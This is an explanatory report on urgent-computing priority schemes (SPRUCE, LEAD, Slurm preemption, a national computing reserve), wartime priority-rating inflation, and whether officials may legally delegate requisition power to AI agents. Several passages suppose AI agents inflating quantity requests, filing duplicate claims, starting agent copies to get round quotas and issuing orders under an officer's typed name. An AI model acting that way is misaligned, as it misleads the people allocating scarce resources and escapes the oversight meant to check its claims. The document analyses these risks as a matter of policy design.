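Running the urgent job next is the mildest option, and Beckman and colleagues recommend it to every centre. But it doesn't help the flood city if the cluster is full of jobs that will run past seven in the morning. Suspending running jobs looks like the best compromise, and older supercomputers did it routinely. By the time of SPRUCE, however, most large machines could no longer do this, so its designers couldn't make it the standard response.

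At first, all three colours just put a job next in line. The University of Chicago and Argonne later gave each colour a different effect on one of their clusters. Yellow raised a job's priority, orange put it next in line, and red let it preempt running jobs. Other centres could treat red differently, so an agent would have to know each centre's policy before choosing a machine.

The designers were working on an "advisor" program to help with that choice. It would estimate the total time on each machine by adding the data transfer, waiting and running times. Suppose the flood forecast takes two hours to run and the city needs it within five. A distant centre that kills running jobs might need an hour to receive the data and ten minutes to clear the nodes, so the forecast would arrive after three hours and ten minutes. A local cluster with no data to move and a four-hour wait would take six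 hours and miss the deadline. The distant centre would therefore suit the city better, but the users whose jobs it killed would lose their work.

Giving a forecast program priority doesn't help if the program crashes. Beckman and colleagues wanted scientists to keep urgent programs in "warm standby", which meant finishing all the development work beforehand and testing the programs regularly. They had no clear answer about whose budget should cover the computing time for the tests.

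### What displaced users get back

The Chicago/Argonne cluster charged users 90% of the standard rate because an urgent job might kill theirs. The discount's value depended on how often that happened and how much work they lost. Suppose a job needs 1,000 processor-hours and would cost 1,000 units at the standard rate, or 900 with the discount. If an urgent job kills it after 200 hours and none of its work was saved, it needs 1,200 hours in total, which cost 1,080 discounted units if the centre charges for the lost hours. The user would save money only if the loss stayed below about 111 hours.

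The scheduler chose which jobs to kill based on how long each had been running, how many nodes it used and how many jobs each user had. A user who saved work every hour or two would lose little when a job was killed and would still get the discount. Beckman and colleagues liked this because it encouraged people to write programs that could survive an interruption.

The designers also suggested refunding the lost hours, giving users extra time as compensation, and letting them return to the top of the queue. To return, a user would have used a "resubmit coupon", valid for one job similar to the one lost. Without it, the user might wait days to get back on the machine. The designers said that the coupon would limit the inconvenience to the time that the urgent job took, but the user would still lose the thirty hours of work.

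Even so, the displaced computing user would do better under these proposals than the flood city's uncompensated builder. Compensation is also much easier to arrange in computing, because the centre already knows exactly how many hours each job used and can return them as credit without going to court.

Some centres now offer users better terms for jobs that can be interrupted. Pittsburgh makes interruptible time free, and Reuther and colleagues describe centres that offer earlier starts or lower prices. But at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen that ran about 3.5 million jobs in a year, few users have chosen interruptible jobs so far, and the centre is looking for better incentives.

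### The software that read the storm warnings

The first serious use of SPRUCE was in weather forecasting. Linked Environments for Atmospheric Discovery (LEAD), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, aimed to start forecasts in response to the weather rather than on a fixed schedule. Its leader, Kelvin Droegemeier, explained in the announcement of SPRUCE, *New computer software enables rapid response to time-critical emergencies* (2006), that storm prediction takes a great deal of computing and that nobody can know in advance when it will be needed.

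LEAD received a limited number of tokens for the 2007 tornado season. During May and June its software checked the National Weather Service's public feed of advisories for signs of severe weather. When it found one, it activated a token at the level of urgency that matched the warning, added a list of users, and started a forecast on the Chicago/Argonne machines. No person had to approve each session, although LEAD's users could also activate tokens by hand.

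This is an early example of software claiming emergency priority within a quota that people had set. LEAD's software relied on advisories that the Weather Service had issued for its own purposes, so it didn't decide whether there was an emergency. The flood city lacks this safeguard, because the flood agent would make the forecast that justified its own claim.

The quota limited the number of sessions, but one session could include hundreds of jobs. A software fault could therefore have used far more computing time than anyone intended before the tokens ran out. Beckman and colleagues show that automatic activation was possible, but they don't report how many tokens the software activated or whether this stopped other users' work, so it is hard to judge how well it worked.

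#### A thousand automatic forecasts

LEAD ran a second automatic system that spring, and its results are much better documented. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois had reserved part of two clusters, Tungsten and Mercury, for the experiment, and the system used no SPRUCE tokens. Software there monitored bulletins from the government's Storm Prediction Center for discussions of developing weather and formal severe weather watches. For each one, it found the centre of the threatened area and launched six-hour forecasts for that area.

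Wilhelmson, Alameda and colleagues count 1,015 of these runs in *LEAD*, their paper on the trigger. A smaller grid spacing, measured in kilometres, gives a more detailed forecast.

| Type of forecast | Runs started | Runs completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km grid | 510 | 372 | 73% |
| 2 km grid | 448 | 252 | 56% |
| 20 km grid, using a more complicated starting procedure | 57 | 13 | 23% |
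| All | 1,015 | 637 | 63% |

The team mainly wanted the 2 km forecasts and used the coarser ones for testing, but almost half of the 2 km runs did not finish. The Mercury cluster completed 68% of them and the Tungsten cluster only 47%. *Linked Environments for Atmospheric Discovery (LEAD)*, by Droegemeier, Alameda and colleagues, attributes the failures to hardware faults, especially on Tungsten, and to problems with file transfers, networks and the forecasting programs' error handling. It reports that later tests were much more reliable.

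These failures happened after the software had received its computing time, so an agent with absolute priority would have encountered the same faulty hardware and broken file transfers. If the flood city's agent killed the planners' simulation to run a forecast that then crashed, the city would lose both. A city that wants to give its agent preemption rights should first find out how often the forecast program finishes.

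The reserved nodes could sit unused on calm days, and on busy days the automatic forecasts filled them, so later forecasts came out too late. The software also ordered duplicate forecasts, because a formal watch often follows soon after a discussion of the same storm and each triggered its own run. Wilhelmson and colleagues proposed cancelling the first run or skipping the second, but either would require a way to tell that the two bulletins covered the same area.

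The plan for the same experiment also called for forecasters to launch one detailed forecast a day by hand, when and where they thought it most useful. The software averaged about eighteen a day over the eight weeks. Choosing one storm a day requires deciding which matters most, a comparison LEAD's trigger did not make.

### What today's schedulers can do

Slurm, the scheduler that the flood city uses, has become the standard for research clusters. It supports most of the responses that SPRUCE's designers described, and SchedMD documents several settings that protect the jobs that emergency work would displace.

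One setting gives a job a grace period to save its work before Slurm cancels it or puts it back in the queue. The default is zero, so jobs get no grace period unless an administrator sets one. Another setting protects a job from being stopped until it has run for a minimum time. This helps short jobs finish, but it would not have helped the planners' simulation, which had already been running for thirty hours. A third setting makes Slurm stop the newest jobs first, which might have saved the simulation if newer jobs held enough nodes.

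Slurm also tries not to stop more jobs than necessary. If an urgent job needs eight nodes and the first list of candidates to stop contains jobs using two, four and eight nodes, Slurm reorders the list so that it can stop the eight-node job alone. However, while backfilling, Slurm holds whole nodes for the urgent job even if the job needs only part of each one, so it can take more of the machine than the job requested.

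Administrators can attach preemption rights to particular projects. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) describes a system that grants projects different service levels based on the urgency of their work, and users choose a level when they submit a job. This is convenient for a laboratory that needs quick results every day, but a standing right is less suitable for emergencies than a SPRUCE token because it works even when there is no emergency. The flood city would need to add its own trigger and time limit, perhaps with a small program that switches the agent's rights on when the mayor declares an emergency and off six hours later.

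#### Preemption against simple priority

Whether preemption is worth the damage depends on how much time it saves. Maheshwari, Borch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating HPC Scheduling Strategies for Urgent Workloads*, using a new cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had not yet opened to users. They simulated 20 users, each submitting 20 jobs at random intervals. In most tests, 5% to 10% of the jobs were urgent. The jobs did almost no real computing but occupied nodes as real jobs would.

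Four of their nine tests are the most useful for comparing the options. A node-minute is one node working for one minute.

| Policy | Average wait, urgent jobs | Average wait, ordinary jobs | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent jobs | – | 153 minutes | None |
| Urgent jobs run next | 4.5 minutes | 207 minutes | None |
| Urgent jobs preempt, and Slurm cancels the stopped jobs | 1.5 minutes | 198 minutes | 258 node-minutes |
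| Urgent jobs preempt, and Slurm requeues the stopped jobs | 5.6 minutes | 221 minutes | At most about 117 node-minutes |

Preemption with cancellation saved urgent jobs only three minutes compared with letting them run next. Preemption with requeueing was slightly slower than no preemption, which suggests that differences this small come partly from the random mix of jobs. These results would make it hard to justify cancelling running jobs and losing their work.

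But the test makes simple priority look better than it would on many real machines. Its jobs had time limits of 3 to 15 minutes, so nodes came free constantly and the next job in line never waited long. On Pittsburgh's cluster, some interruptible jobs may run for 21 days. If jobs like that fill a machine, an urgent job could wait days even if it is next in line, while preemption would still take minutes. A centre should check how long its own jobs run before deciding that it doesn't need preemption.

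Maheshwari and colleagues recommend preemption for urgent jobs shorter than 15 minutes, and higher priority without preemption for urgent jobs longer than an hour. That seems reasonable for routine work with a deadline, but it would be a poor rule for the flood city, where a two-hour forecast might be useless unless it started by five in the morning. Even with preemption, urgent jobs in one test waited 49 minutes on average because so many arrived together.

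The researchers couldn't measure exactly how much work the requeued jobs lost, because Slurm's logs listed those jobs as completed rather than preempted. A reviewer auditing those logs could conclude that nobody had lost anything. The information may still exist, since Pitt CRC shows its users an option that lists every attempt at a job, including the ones that Slurm stopped. The flood city should list every attempt by default for any job its agent displaces.

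### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

SPRUCE covered a handful of research centres. The US government has considered a much larger scheme, a national reserve of computing power for emergencies, after an improvised effort during the Covid-19 pandemic.

In March 2020 government agencies, universities and companies formed a consortium to lend their supercomputers to coronavirus researchers. It grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Members took part voluntarily and worked out the procedures as they went. Other scientists had to wait to run their own research while the machines were used for coronavirus work.

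The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) sets out a plan for a permanent version. It compares the Reserve to the merchant marine, whose civilian ships can support the military in wartime. A programme office would write the rules for starting and ending an activation, run at least one exercise a year, and match researchers with machines. A separate federal body would approve each activation, so the office that wanted to use the Reserve couldn't activate it alone. The same rule would be sensible for an AI agent.

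The plan is also designed to avoid leaving machines idle. The government would pay for about 20% more computing capacity than agencies needed for their usual work. In return, the centres would give up a much larger share of their machines in an emergency. Scientists could use the extra capacity in normal times, which would in effect compensate them in advance for being displaced. The programme office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, in addition to the cost of the extra capacity.

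The main uncertainty was how free the centres were to refuse. The blueprint mentions incentives for centres to volunteer. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise, responding to the government's request for ideas, argued that a member shouldn't be able to opt out when its machines matched a need. That would bring the Reserve closer to a priority order, though only for centres that had agreed to join.

In August 2024 twenty experts, mostly from government, tested the idea in a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of an imaginary crisis. They considered a large gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, found that the participants hadn't settled what size of disaster should activate the Reserve, or whether it should support research or immediate decisions such as evacuation routes.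 The flood city would need help with immediate decisions, and the blueprint's process for submitting and reviewing research proposals would probably be too slow for that.

The participants thought that agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly with enough effort, but they were more worried about legal authority. Getting permission to share machines or data with another agency may take months, and sometimes requires an act of Congress or an order from the executive branch. An AI agent could find a suitable supercomputer in seconds and still have no right to use it, so Cohen and Patel conclude that agencies should put the legal authority in place before a crisis.

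The Reserve was not yet operating at the time of the exercise. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes its pilot office as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. The office's members include the Departments of Defense and Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The latest activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025.

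## What happens when too many requests are marked urgent?

Even with preemption, urgent jobs in the Oak Ridge tests sometimes had to wait for each other. As more requests get the right to go first, each gains less from it and the rest wait longer. The same problem arose across the United States during the Second World War, when military buyers gave so many orders a high priority that the ratings no longer determined who got steel.

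### A queue with two classes

Suppose a machine takes an average of one hour per job and is busy 90% of the time. If it runs jobs in order of arrival, the average job finishes ten hours after its user submits it.

Now let users mark some jobs urgent. An urgent job interrupts any ordinary job, which later resumes from where it stopped, so urgent jobs wait only for other urgent jobs. Call the urgent load ρu, meaning the fraction of the machine's time that urgent jobs take up. The average time from submission to completion is then:

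- 1/(1 − ρu) hours for an urgent job
- 1/((1 − ρu)(1 − 0.9)) hours for an ordinary job

The second formula follows from the first. On average there are nine jobs waiting or running, whatever order the machine takes them in. With an urgent load of 0.1, about 0.11 of those nine are urgent and 8.89 are ordinary. Ordinary jobs arrive at a rate of 0.8 an hour, so each spends an average of 8.89 divided by 0.8, or 11.1 hours, waiting or running.

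| Urgent load (total load 0.9) | Urgent job | Ordinary job | Time saved by marking a job urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 hours | 11.1 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |
| 0.9 (every job) | 10 hours | – | – |

At an urgent load of 0.1 the system works well, with urgent jobs finishing in about an hour and ordinary jobs delayed by only about an hour each. At 0.8, a real emergency takes more than four times as long as it does at 0.1, and the few remaining ordinary jobs take more than two days. When every job is urgent, they take ten hours on average, the same as when none are. The average over all jobs is ten hours in every row, because marking a job urgent delays other jobs and adds no machine time.

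The last column shows why the problem gets worse by itself. A user with a routine job saves 10 hours by calling it urgent when few others do, and 45 hours when most others do. Users are therefore most tempted to exaggerate when the mark is already losing its value.

These figures assume that jobs arrive at random but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and that job lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. They also assume that both classes have the same mix of lengths, each class runs in order of arrival, interrupting a job wastes no time or work, and no request is withdrawn. Real systems often do worse, because interrupted jobs can lose work and a flood brings many urgent requests at once. The formulas hold only if the total load stays below 1. If urgent jobs took up 0.8 of the machine's capacity and ordinary jobs needed another 0.3,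 the ordinary queue would grow without limit.

### How the wartime ratings multiplied

American industry was in that last position by the spring of 1942. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, puts the contracts placed in the first half of that year at over $100 billion, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year.

The priority system began in the summer of 1940 with ratings for special military orders. By March 1941 it had three letter ratings, A, B and C, each with ten steps, and factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. Many orders soon had the top rating, A-1. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, attribute this partly to officials who gave every contract A-1 so that nobody could blame them for a late delivery. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten further steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j.

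Contractors added to the inflation of ratings because a company with an A-rated order could apply the rating to any material it judged necessary for the work. Ratings had no expiry date and bore little relation to how much material existed. People called a rating a "hunting license" because buyers held rights to more metal than the mills could make.

In June 1942, when Washington was receiving as many as 130,000 applications for priority help in a week, the War Production Board added new priority ratings. According to the Office for Emergency Management's bulletin *Victory*, the new ratings of AAA, AA-1, AA-2 and so on all outranked A-1-a. The old top rating, AA, became AA-2. The Board wanted to reserve the new ratings for specific quantities of the most urgent goods.

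A new top grade recreates the conditions in the first row of the table, but only until other buyers get the grade too. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation building the atomic bomb, ran into this problem early in 1943, when it needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric. According to its own history (Manhattan District, 1947), about 80% of the company's orders were already rated AA-1, a grade less than a year old, while the project was rated only AA-3. The District had to raise its order to AAA to get the equipment on time. General Electric was probably a worse case than most, since so many war programmes needed electrical equipment.

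AAA ratings kept their value for longer, probably because their use was tightly controlled, judging by the District's records. The Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each use. It let the District issue AAA ratings itself because explaining them would have revealed the secret, but only one liaison officer in Washington could issue them, and each use had to be reported to two agencies within 24 hours. Over five months in 1944 and 1945, the District accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA ratings. An AAA rating was not always enough, so the District also obtained well over a thousand directives, each requiring a particular factory to make the District's goods before anything else.

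The District also chose not to make some priority claims it could have made. In early 1944 its Los Alamos laboratory needed seventy machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. Overriding other customers would have hurt important programmes, so the liaison office looked for used tools and found all seventy at an aircraft plant whose contracts the government was cancelling. An AI agent that could issue a top rating in a second would have little reason to make that search unless its instructions required it.

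### From rank to quantity

The Board's first replacement for the ratings was the Production Requirements Plan, under which every large metal-using plant reported its orders and stocks to Washington and received its own ration. Critics pointed out that if officials lost one plant's form, the plant might have to close even if it made a vital part for a bombsight. The Board soon moved to a less centralised scheme, the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942 and made compulsory in July 1943. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and worked like this:

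1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army or Navy, added up what its programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply.
3. A committee divided the supply among the agencies.
4. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, giving each an allotment number that worked as a ration ticket.
5. The contractors passed parts of their allotments to subcontractors, until the tickets reached the mills.

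An agency that wanted more steel for tanks now had to use less for its own trucks or persuade the committee to increase its share. Under the ratings, exaggerated claims had mostly hurt other agencies. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, describes the change as a move from a queue to a rationing system.

The old ratings still applied to other materials and to conflicts over delivery. The Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942), the same bulletin under a new publisher, explained that an AA-3 order with an allotment number went ahead of an AA-3 order without one but behind any AA-2X order. Agencies could also promise part of their future supply, up to 80% of the current allotment for the next quarter, 60% for the one after and 40% for later quarters. This gave contractors some certainty while leaving room for new needs.

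Quotas gave agencies a reason to exaggerate how much they needed rather than how urgently they needed it, because they knew the Board would cut their requests. In the fourth quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons, still about 10% more than it expected the mills to make. The number of claimants also grew, from seven at the start to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

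Landon-Lane and Rockoff make a good case that the Plan was not responsible for the huge rise in American arms production, though historians have often credited it. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the Plan became compulsory. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests that the worst shortages had eased by then.

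Cutting the total programme may have helped production more than quotas did. The Army supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what industry produced. *Full Tide of War* argues that no system of controls could have worked without such cuts. The wartime record is therefore strong evidence that ratings fail when demand far exceeds supply, but weak evidence that quotas rescued production.

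### Urgency codes in peacetime

People also overuse urgent marks when there is no war or general shortage. The Federal Supply Service, which bought goods for US government agencies, let its customers put a code on each order to show its urgency. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined civil and military orders in three regions and found that 79% of the high-priority orders in its sample had invalid codes (*Need for Improvements in the Federal Supply Service's Priority Requisitioning System*, 1978).

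The misuse was expensive, though an invalid code isn't proof of dishonesty and three regions may not represent the whole country. When the nearest depot couldn't fill a high-priority order, the computer usually sent it to another depot, which added about $1.06 million in transport costs in a year. Routine orders took longer because staff were busy with supposedly urgent ones. The Supply Service thought its customers should fix the problem, since they chose the codes. GAO agreed that the customers were responsible but wanted the Service to do what it could to enforce the rules.

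A later audit of military supply, GAO's *Defense Inventory*, found that customers missed the deadline for submitting 61% of their high-priority requisitions. A late submission may mean that the unit didn't need the goods urgently, though slow paperwork might explain some of the delays. One Army programme required units to request high priority for repair parts regardless of urgency, so clerks had to misuse the priority code to follow instructions.

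The military now checks some priority codes automatically. *Uniform Material Movement and Issue Priority System*, from a Navy training manual, explains that a code combines the military importance of the unit with the urgency of its need. Software at the Defense Logistics Agency compares certain high-priority codes with a list of the units entitled to use them. It downgrades requests from any other unit but leaves the urgency the unit stated unchanged. A front-line unit can therefore still mark ordinary paint as urgent, although the software would catch a supply depot that claimed a front-line unit's priority.

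### Five remedies

GAO recommended that the Defense Logistics Agency calculate the extra cost of handling high-priority requisitions and charge customers for it, and GAO lists the recommendation as implemented. A charge discourages clerks from needlessly marking an order for paint as urgent, but it works less well on buyers who spend someone else's money, and a poor county might hesitate to pay it in a real flood.

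| Remedy | Example | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Controlled Materials Plan allotments | The total each agency can claim | Agencies overstate their needs to get a bigger share |
| Prices | Charges for high-priority military requisitions | Casual use | Rich or careless buyers still claim too much |
| Penalties | Fines and prison under the Controlled Materials Plan | Deliberate abuse | Someone has to prove afterwards that the need was false |
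| Scarce tokens | SPRUCE tokens | The number of urgent sessions | One session can contain a very large claim |
| Central ranking | Wartime directives to factories | Conflicts between particular orders | A few officials must understand every programme and can become a bottleneck |

Quotas are probably the best foundation for allocating a scarce physical resource, because they are the only remedy here that directly keeps total claims close to the supply. But they handle surprises poorly, so a small reserve under central control would be a sensible addition to any quota. The designers of the Production Requirements Plan meant to hold back such a "kitty" of materials for emergencies and mistakes. Judging by the Manhattan District's directives, central ranking works for hundreds of exceptional cases, but the 130,000 applications a week suggest that it can't handle every request.

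### When software makes the requests

All the evidence so far concerns people filling in forms, so we can only infer how it applies to AI agents. The most obvious difference is volume. *Defense Inventory* reports that military customers submitted multiple requisitions for the same item on the same day about 755,000 times. Each requisition took someone a little effort, whereas an agent could refile a claim every few seconds until it got an answer.

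Duplicate claims do more damage than exaggerated ones if the system acts on them, because they add work as well as changing its order. Suppose duplicates in the queue above raise the urgent load from 0.8 to 0.85 while the ordinary load stays at 0.1. Urgent jobs slow from 5 hours to 6.7, and ordinary jobs from 50 hours to 133. A scheduler could avoid much of this delay by giving each need a single identifier and rejecting repeats. It would also have to count claims by agency, since an agency that reached its limit could otherwise start another copy of its agent.

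Wartime factories with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them by date of receipt, so the Navy could get electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year while more urgent Army orders waited. If every agent holds the top rating, the same rule would favour whichever agent sends its request a few milliseconds earlier, regardless of need.

Agents from different agencies could also inflate their quantities. Suppose a depot has sixteen pumps, and the flood city and a hospital need twelve each. If the depot divides them in proportion to the requests, each gets eight. If the city's agent asks for thirty-six, the city gets twelve and the hospital gets four. If the hospital's agent then also asks for thirty-six, each gets eight again, but the requests no longer show how many pumps either one needs. This can happen without malice if each agent aims only to protect its own agency and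 can see how the depot divides the pumps.

*Full Tide of War* describes much the same behaviour among supply officers, few of whom knew or cared about any programme but their own. It blames this partly on their passionate loyalty. An AI agent might lack that passion, but its view would be just as narrow if its instructions mentioned only one agency's needs.

Software could also make some of this easier to control. The Manhattan District returned its surplus metal at the end of each quarter, whereas an agent could release unneeded pumps as soon as the forecast improved. The depot could compare each request with river gauge readings and past use, and give less weight to agents whose earlier requests had proved too high. Experiments would be needed to find out whether agents would report their needs honestly under such rules, because the wartime records can't show this.

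Someone would still have to decide between the hospital and the substation. In 1942 Donald Nelson, who headed the War Production Board, had legal power over all priority ratings, but he let the military assign its own to avoid disrupting a working system. When the Board tried to take back control of production that autumn, the services resisted, and the dispute ended in a compromise. The city and the hospital may not have a common superior. If they don't, their agents could keep exchanging claims indefinitely, because neither would have to give way.

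## Can an official legally delegate this power to an AI system?

The flood example has so far assumed that the city could lawfully let an AI agent order pumps and take trucks. No court seems to have ruled on such a grant. Rulings on human delegates, computer-generated letters and wartime requisitions suggest that software may prepare an emergency claim almost anywhere but usually needs explicit legislation to make one alone.

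The grant is valid only if the legislature can give the power to somebody else, the official who receives it can pass it on, and a court will accept the software's output as an official decision. For example, a state legislature could validly let a governor commandeer trucks, but the governor might still have no right to let a program choose which trucks to take.

### What a legislature may give away

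The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But it may let an agency work out how to apply a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine Supreme Court justices kept that test.

The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set their contribution for early 2022 at 25.2% of the relevant revenue. The Court rejected the challengers' argument that Congress had to put a numerical limit on such a charge. It held that Congress had to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and had done both by telling the FCC to raise a "sufficient"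 sum for the services and recipients described in the statute.

Few statutes fail this test. According to *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment named after the case, the Court has struck down only two statutes on nondelegation grounds, both in 1935. A statute that let an emergency agency requisition pumps, fuel and vehicles to protect life during a declared flood would be unlikely to fail, even if it didn't cap the number of pumps.

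A vague statute would be riskier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the Court left the old test alone because it had already restrained agencies in other ways. One is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic or political importance. A national scheme of automated requisition might be such a step, though an order for twelve pumps is not.

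It is also unclear whether Congress could name a machine as the recipient of a power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, because it let private parties with their own interests govern their rivals. Software has no commercial interests of its own, but the company that supplies it may. If a cloud provider built the flood agent and also rented out the processors that the agent claims, the removals company's lawyers would certainly cite *Carter Coal*.

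The flood city gets its powers from its state, so these federal rulings would guide a court there but not settle the question. State courts often limit delegation more strictly than the Supreme Court does.

### Passing the power on

The leading American decision on subdelegation is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the FCC to determine which parts of the big phone companies' networks their rivals could use. The FCC left much of this to state regulators, who would define each local market and judge whether rivals could compete there without that access.

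The court struck the arrangement down. It held that federal officials may delegate decisions to their subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise, but may delegate them to outsiders only if Congress has affirmatively allowed it. This rule applied even though the outsiders in this case were public bodies. An agency remains responsible for its subordinates' decisions, but the public may not know whom to blame for an outsider's, and the outsider may pursue goals that Congress never set. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, says the opinion brought order to what had seemed like doctrinal chaos.

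An AI agent is hard to classify as either a subordinate or an outsider. If the city runs a fixed version of the software on its own machines, the agent resembles a subordinate, because there is no obvious outside party to blame. If a vendor hosts the model and changes it every few weeks, an outsider has a part in the decision. The court's concern about delegates who drift from their purpose also applies to AI systems, whose goals may differ from the ones their users intended.

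The Defense Production Act limits delegation more than the general doctrine does. It lets the President delegate powers to "any officer or agency of the Government" and authorise them to redelegate. Software is neither an officer nor an agency, so it would be hard to argue that an AI agent could itself hold the priority power. An agency might still use one as a tool, but the legal question would then be how much of the decision the tool makes.

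#### Advice, facts and rubber stamps

The D.C. Circuit allowed outsiders three roles in an agency's decisions. An agency can make its permission depend on a relevant decision by someone else, as when a federal official gave seashore vehicle permits only to drivers who had a permit from the neighbouring town. It can also use outsiders to gather facts or to give advice. So a federal agency could safely let an AI agent read the gauges and recommend requisitioning twelve pumps.

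The court rejected the FCC's description of the state regulators as fact-finders because the regulators were also defining markets and applying a general standard to each one. A flood agent does much the same when it decides what counts as a serious threat and then whether the substation faces one.

If the AI agent only makes recommendations, an official must make the decision, and the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court differ on how much independent judgment that requires. The D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions while calling them advice. In 2025 the challengers made a similar argument about the private company that prepares the FCC's financial projections, because the FCC rarely changed them. The Supreme Court said the approval rate did not matter. It was enough that the projections could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless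 of how freely given".

That ruling helps an official who approves every order the flood agent drafts. The Court's reasoning made sense for the FCC, because a high approval rate might mean inattention, but it might also mean that the two bodies had already discussed the figures or that the company's task left little to dispute. It is just as hard to tell why an officer approved 500 pump orders out of 500. However, the Court was deciding a constitutional challenge, while the 2004 case concerned what Congress had authorised, so the warning against rubber stamps may still matter when a statute requires a particular official to decide.

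Treating an official's silence as approval is legally riskier than having the official approve quickly. Under the FCC's rules, the published contribution rate is "deemed approved" if the agency does nothing for fourteen days, and the challengers said this let a private company's figures become law by default. The Court rejected the argument because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the fourteen days began. The ruling gives little support to an arrangement in which an agent announces a pump order and sends it ten minutes later unless someone objects, because that order has had no such review.

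#### Work reserved for government employees

A separate set of federal rules limits the work agencies may give to contractors. Under the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, a function is "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include binding the United States by contract or order and significantly affecting private people's property, but not gathering information or giving advice.

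Taking someone's trucks is clearly on the reserved side of that line. A contractor who may not sign a requisition presumably can't get around the rule by selling the agency a program that signs it. The rules are less clear when federal employees run the software themselves, because they govern who performs the work and Congress wrote them with contractors in mind. They also don't bind cities, though many cities would find the line useful.

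### Whose signature is on the order?

For rated orders under the Defense Production Act, the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "person" as any individual, corporation, partnership, association or other organised group, and includes authorised state and local governments. The definition doesn't mention software, but if the flood city had authority to place rated orders, the city would be the person placing them, whatever program it used.

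The signature requirement is a bigger obstacle. The signer must be "an individual authorized to sign rated orders" for the person placing the order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations. A corporation is a person under these rules but not an individual, so "individual" almost certainly means a human being. A federal appeals court read the word that way in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), when it held that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law.

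An electronic order needs only the individual's name, though, so the flood agent could produce an order that looks complete by typing the duty officer's name at the bottom. The regulation doesn't specify whether the officer has to read it first. It could be read generously, so that the officer can approve a class of orders in advance and let the program attach the name to each, or strictly, so that the officer has to know about each order. The strict reading seems better, because the signature certifies that the order is authorised and that the buyer is following the rules, including the ban on ordering more than it needs, and an officer who was asleep can hardly have certified that the city needed twelve pumps. No court is known to have chosen between the two readings.

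The supplier bears much of the risk. The Department of Commerce's *Step-by-Step Guide* warns that an incomplete order doesn't protect the supplier against claims. The hire firm can see the officer's name on the order but not whether the officer approved it. If the firm diverts the builder's pumps and a court later finds the signature invalid, the firm might have to pay the builder.

The rules for trucks and emergency supplies use the same wording about an individual's signature, according to the eCFR and FindLaw. The rules for allocation orders are narrower. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* requires the signature or name of an authorised Commerce Department official or employee, and for energy, the Secretary of Energy signs, according to FindLaw. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the priority rules in 2024, it updated definitions and sample ratings but listed no change to the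 signature requirement.

Ordinary purchases are much easier to automate. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. The flood agent could therefore buy diesel for the city, but it probably couldn't certify on its own that the city's order goes ahead of everyone else's.

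### Does a machine's output count as a decision?

In 2018 an Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, found out that an official letter may contain no decision. He owed about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in interest, according to the article *‘It is a bad look’*. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a computer-generated letter that appeared to say that paying about A$839,000 would settle the whole debt. The letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name in the signature block. In May 2016 the office decided that he still owed interest, and he argued that the letter had already waived it.

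The first judge found no sign that an authorised officer had deliberated about the interest, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. On appeal, two of three judges agreed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) that there had been no decision. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The officer had put details into a template without reaching a conclusion about waiving the interest. Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

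Justice Kerr dissented, and according to QUT's law research blog, the dissent was a call to change the legal idea of a decision. The objection is strong because people who receive official letters cannot check what an official was thinking. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer-generated letters and the law* (2019) says most people would assume such a letter was the tax office's decision.

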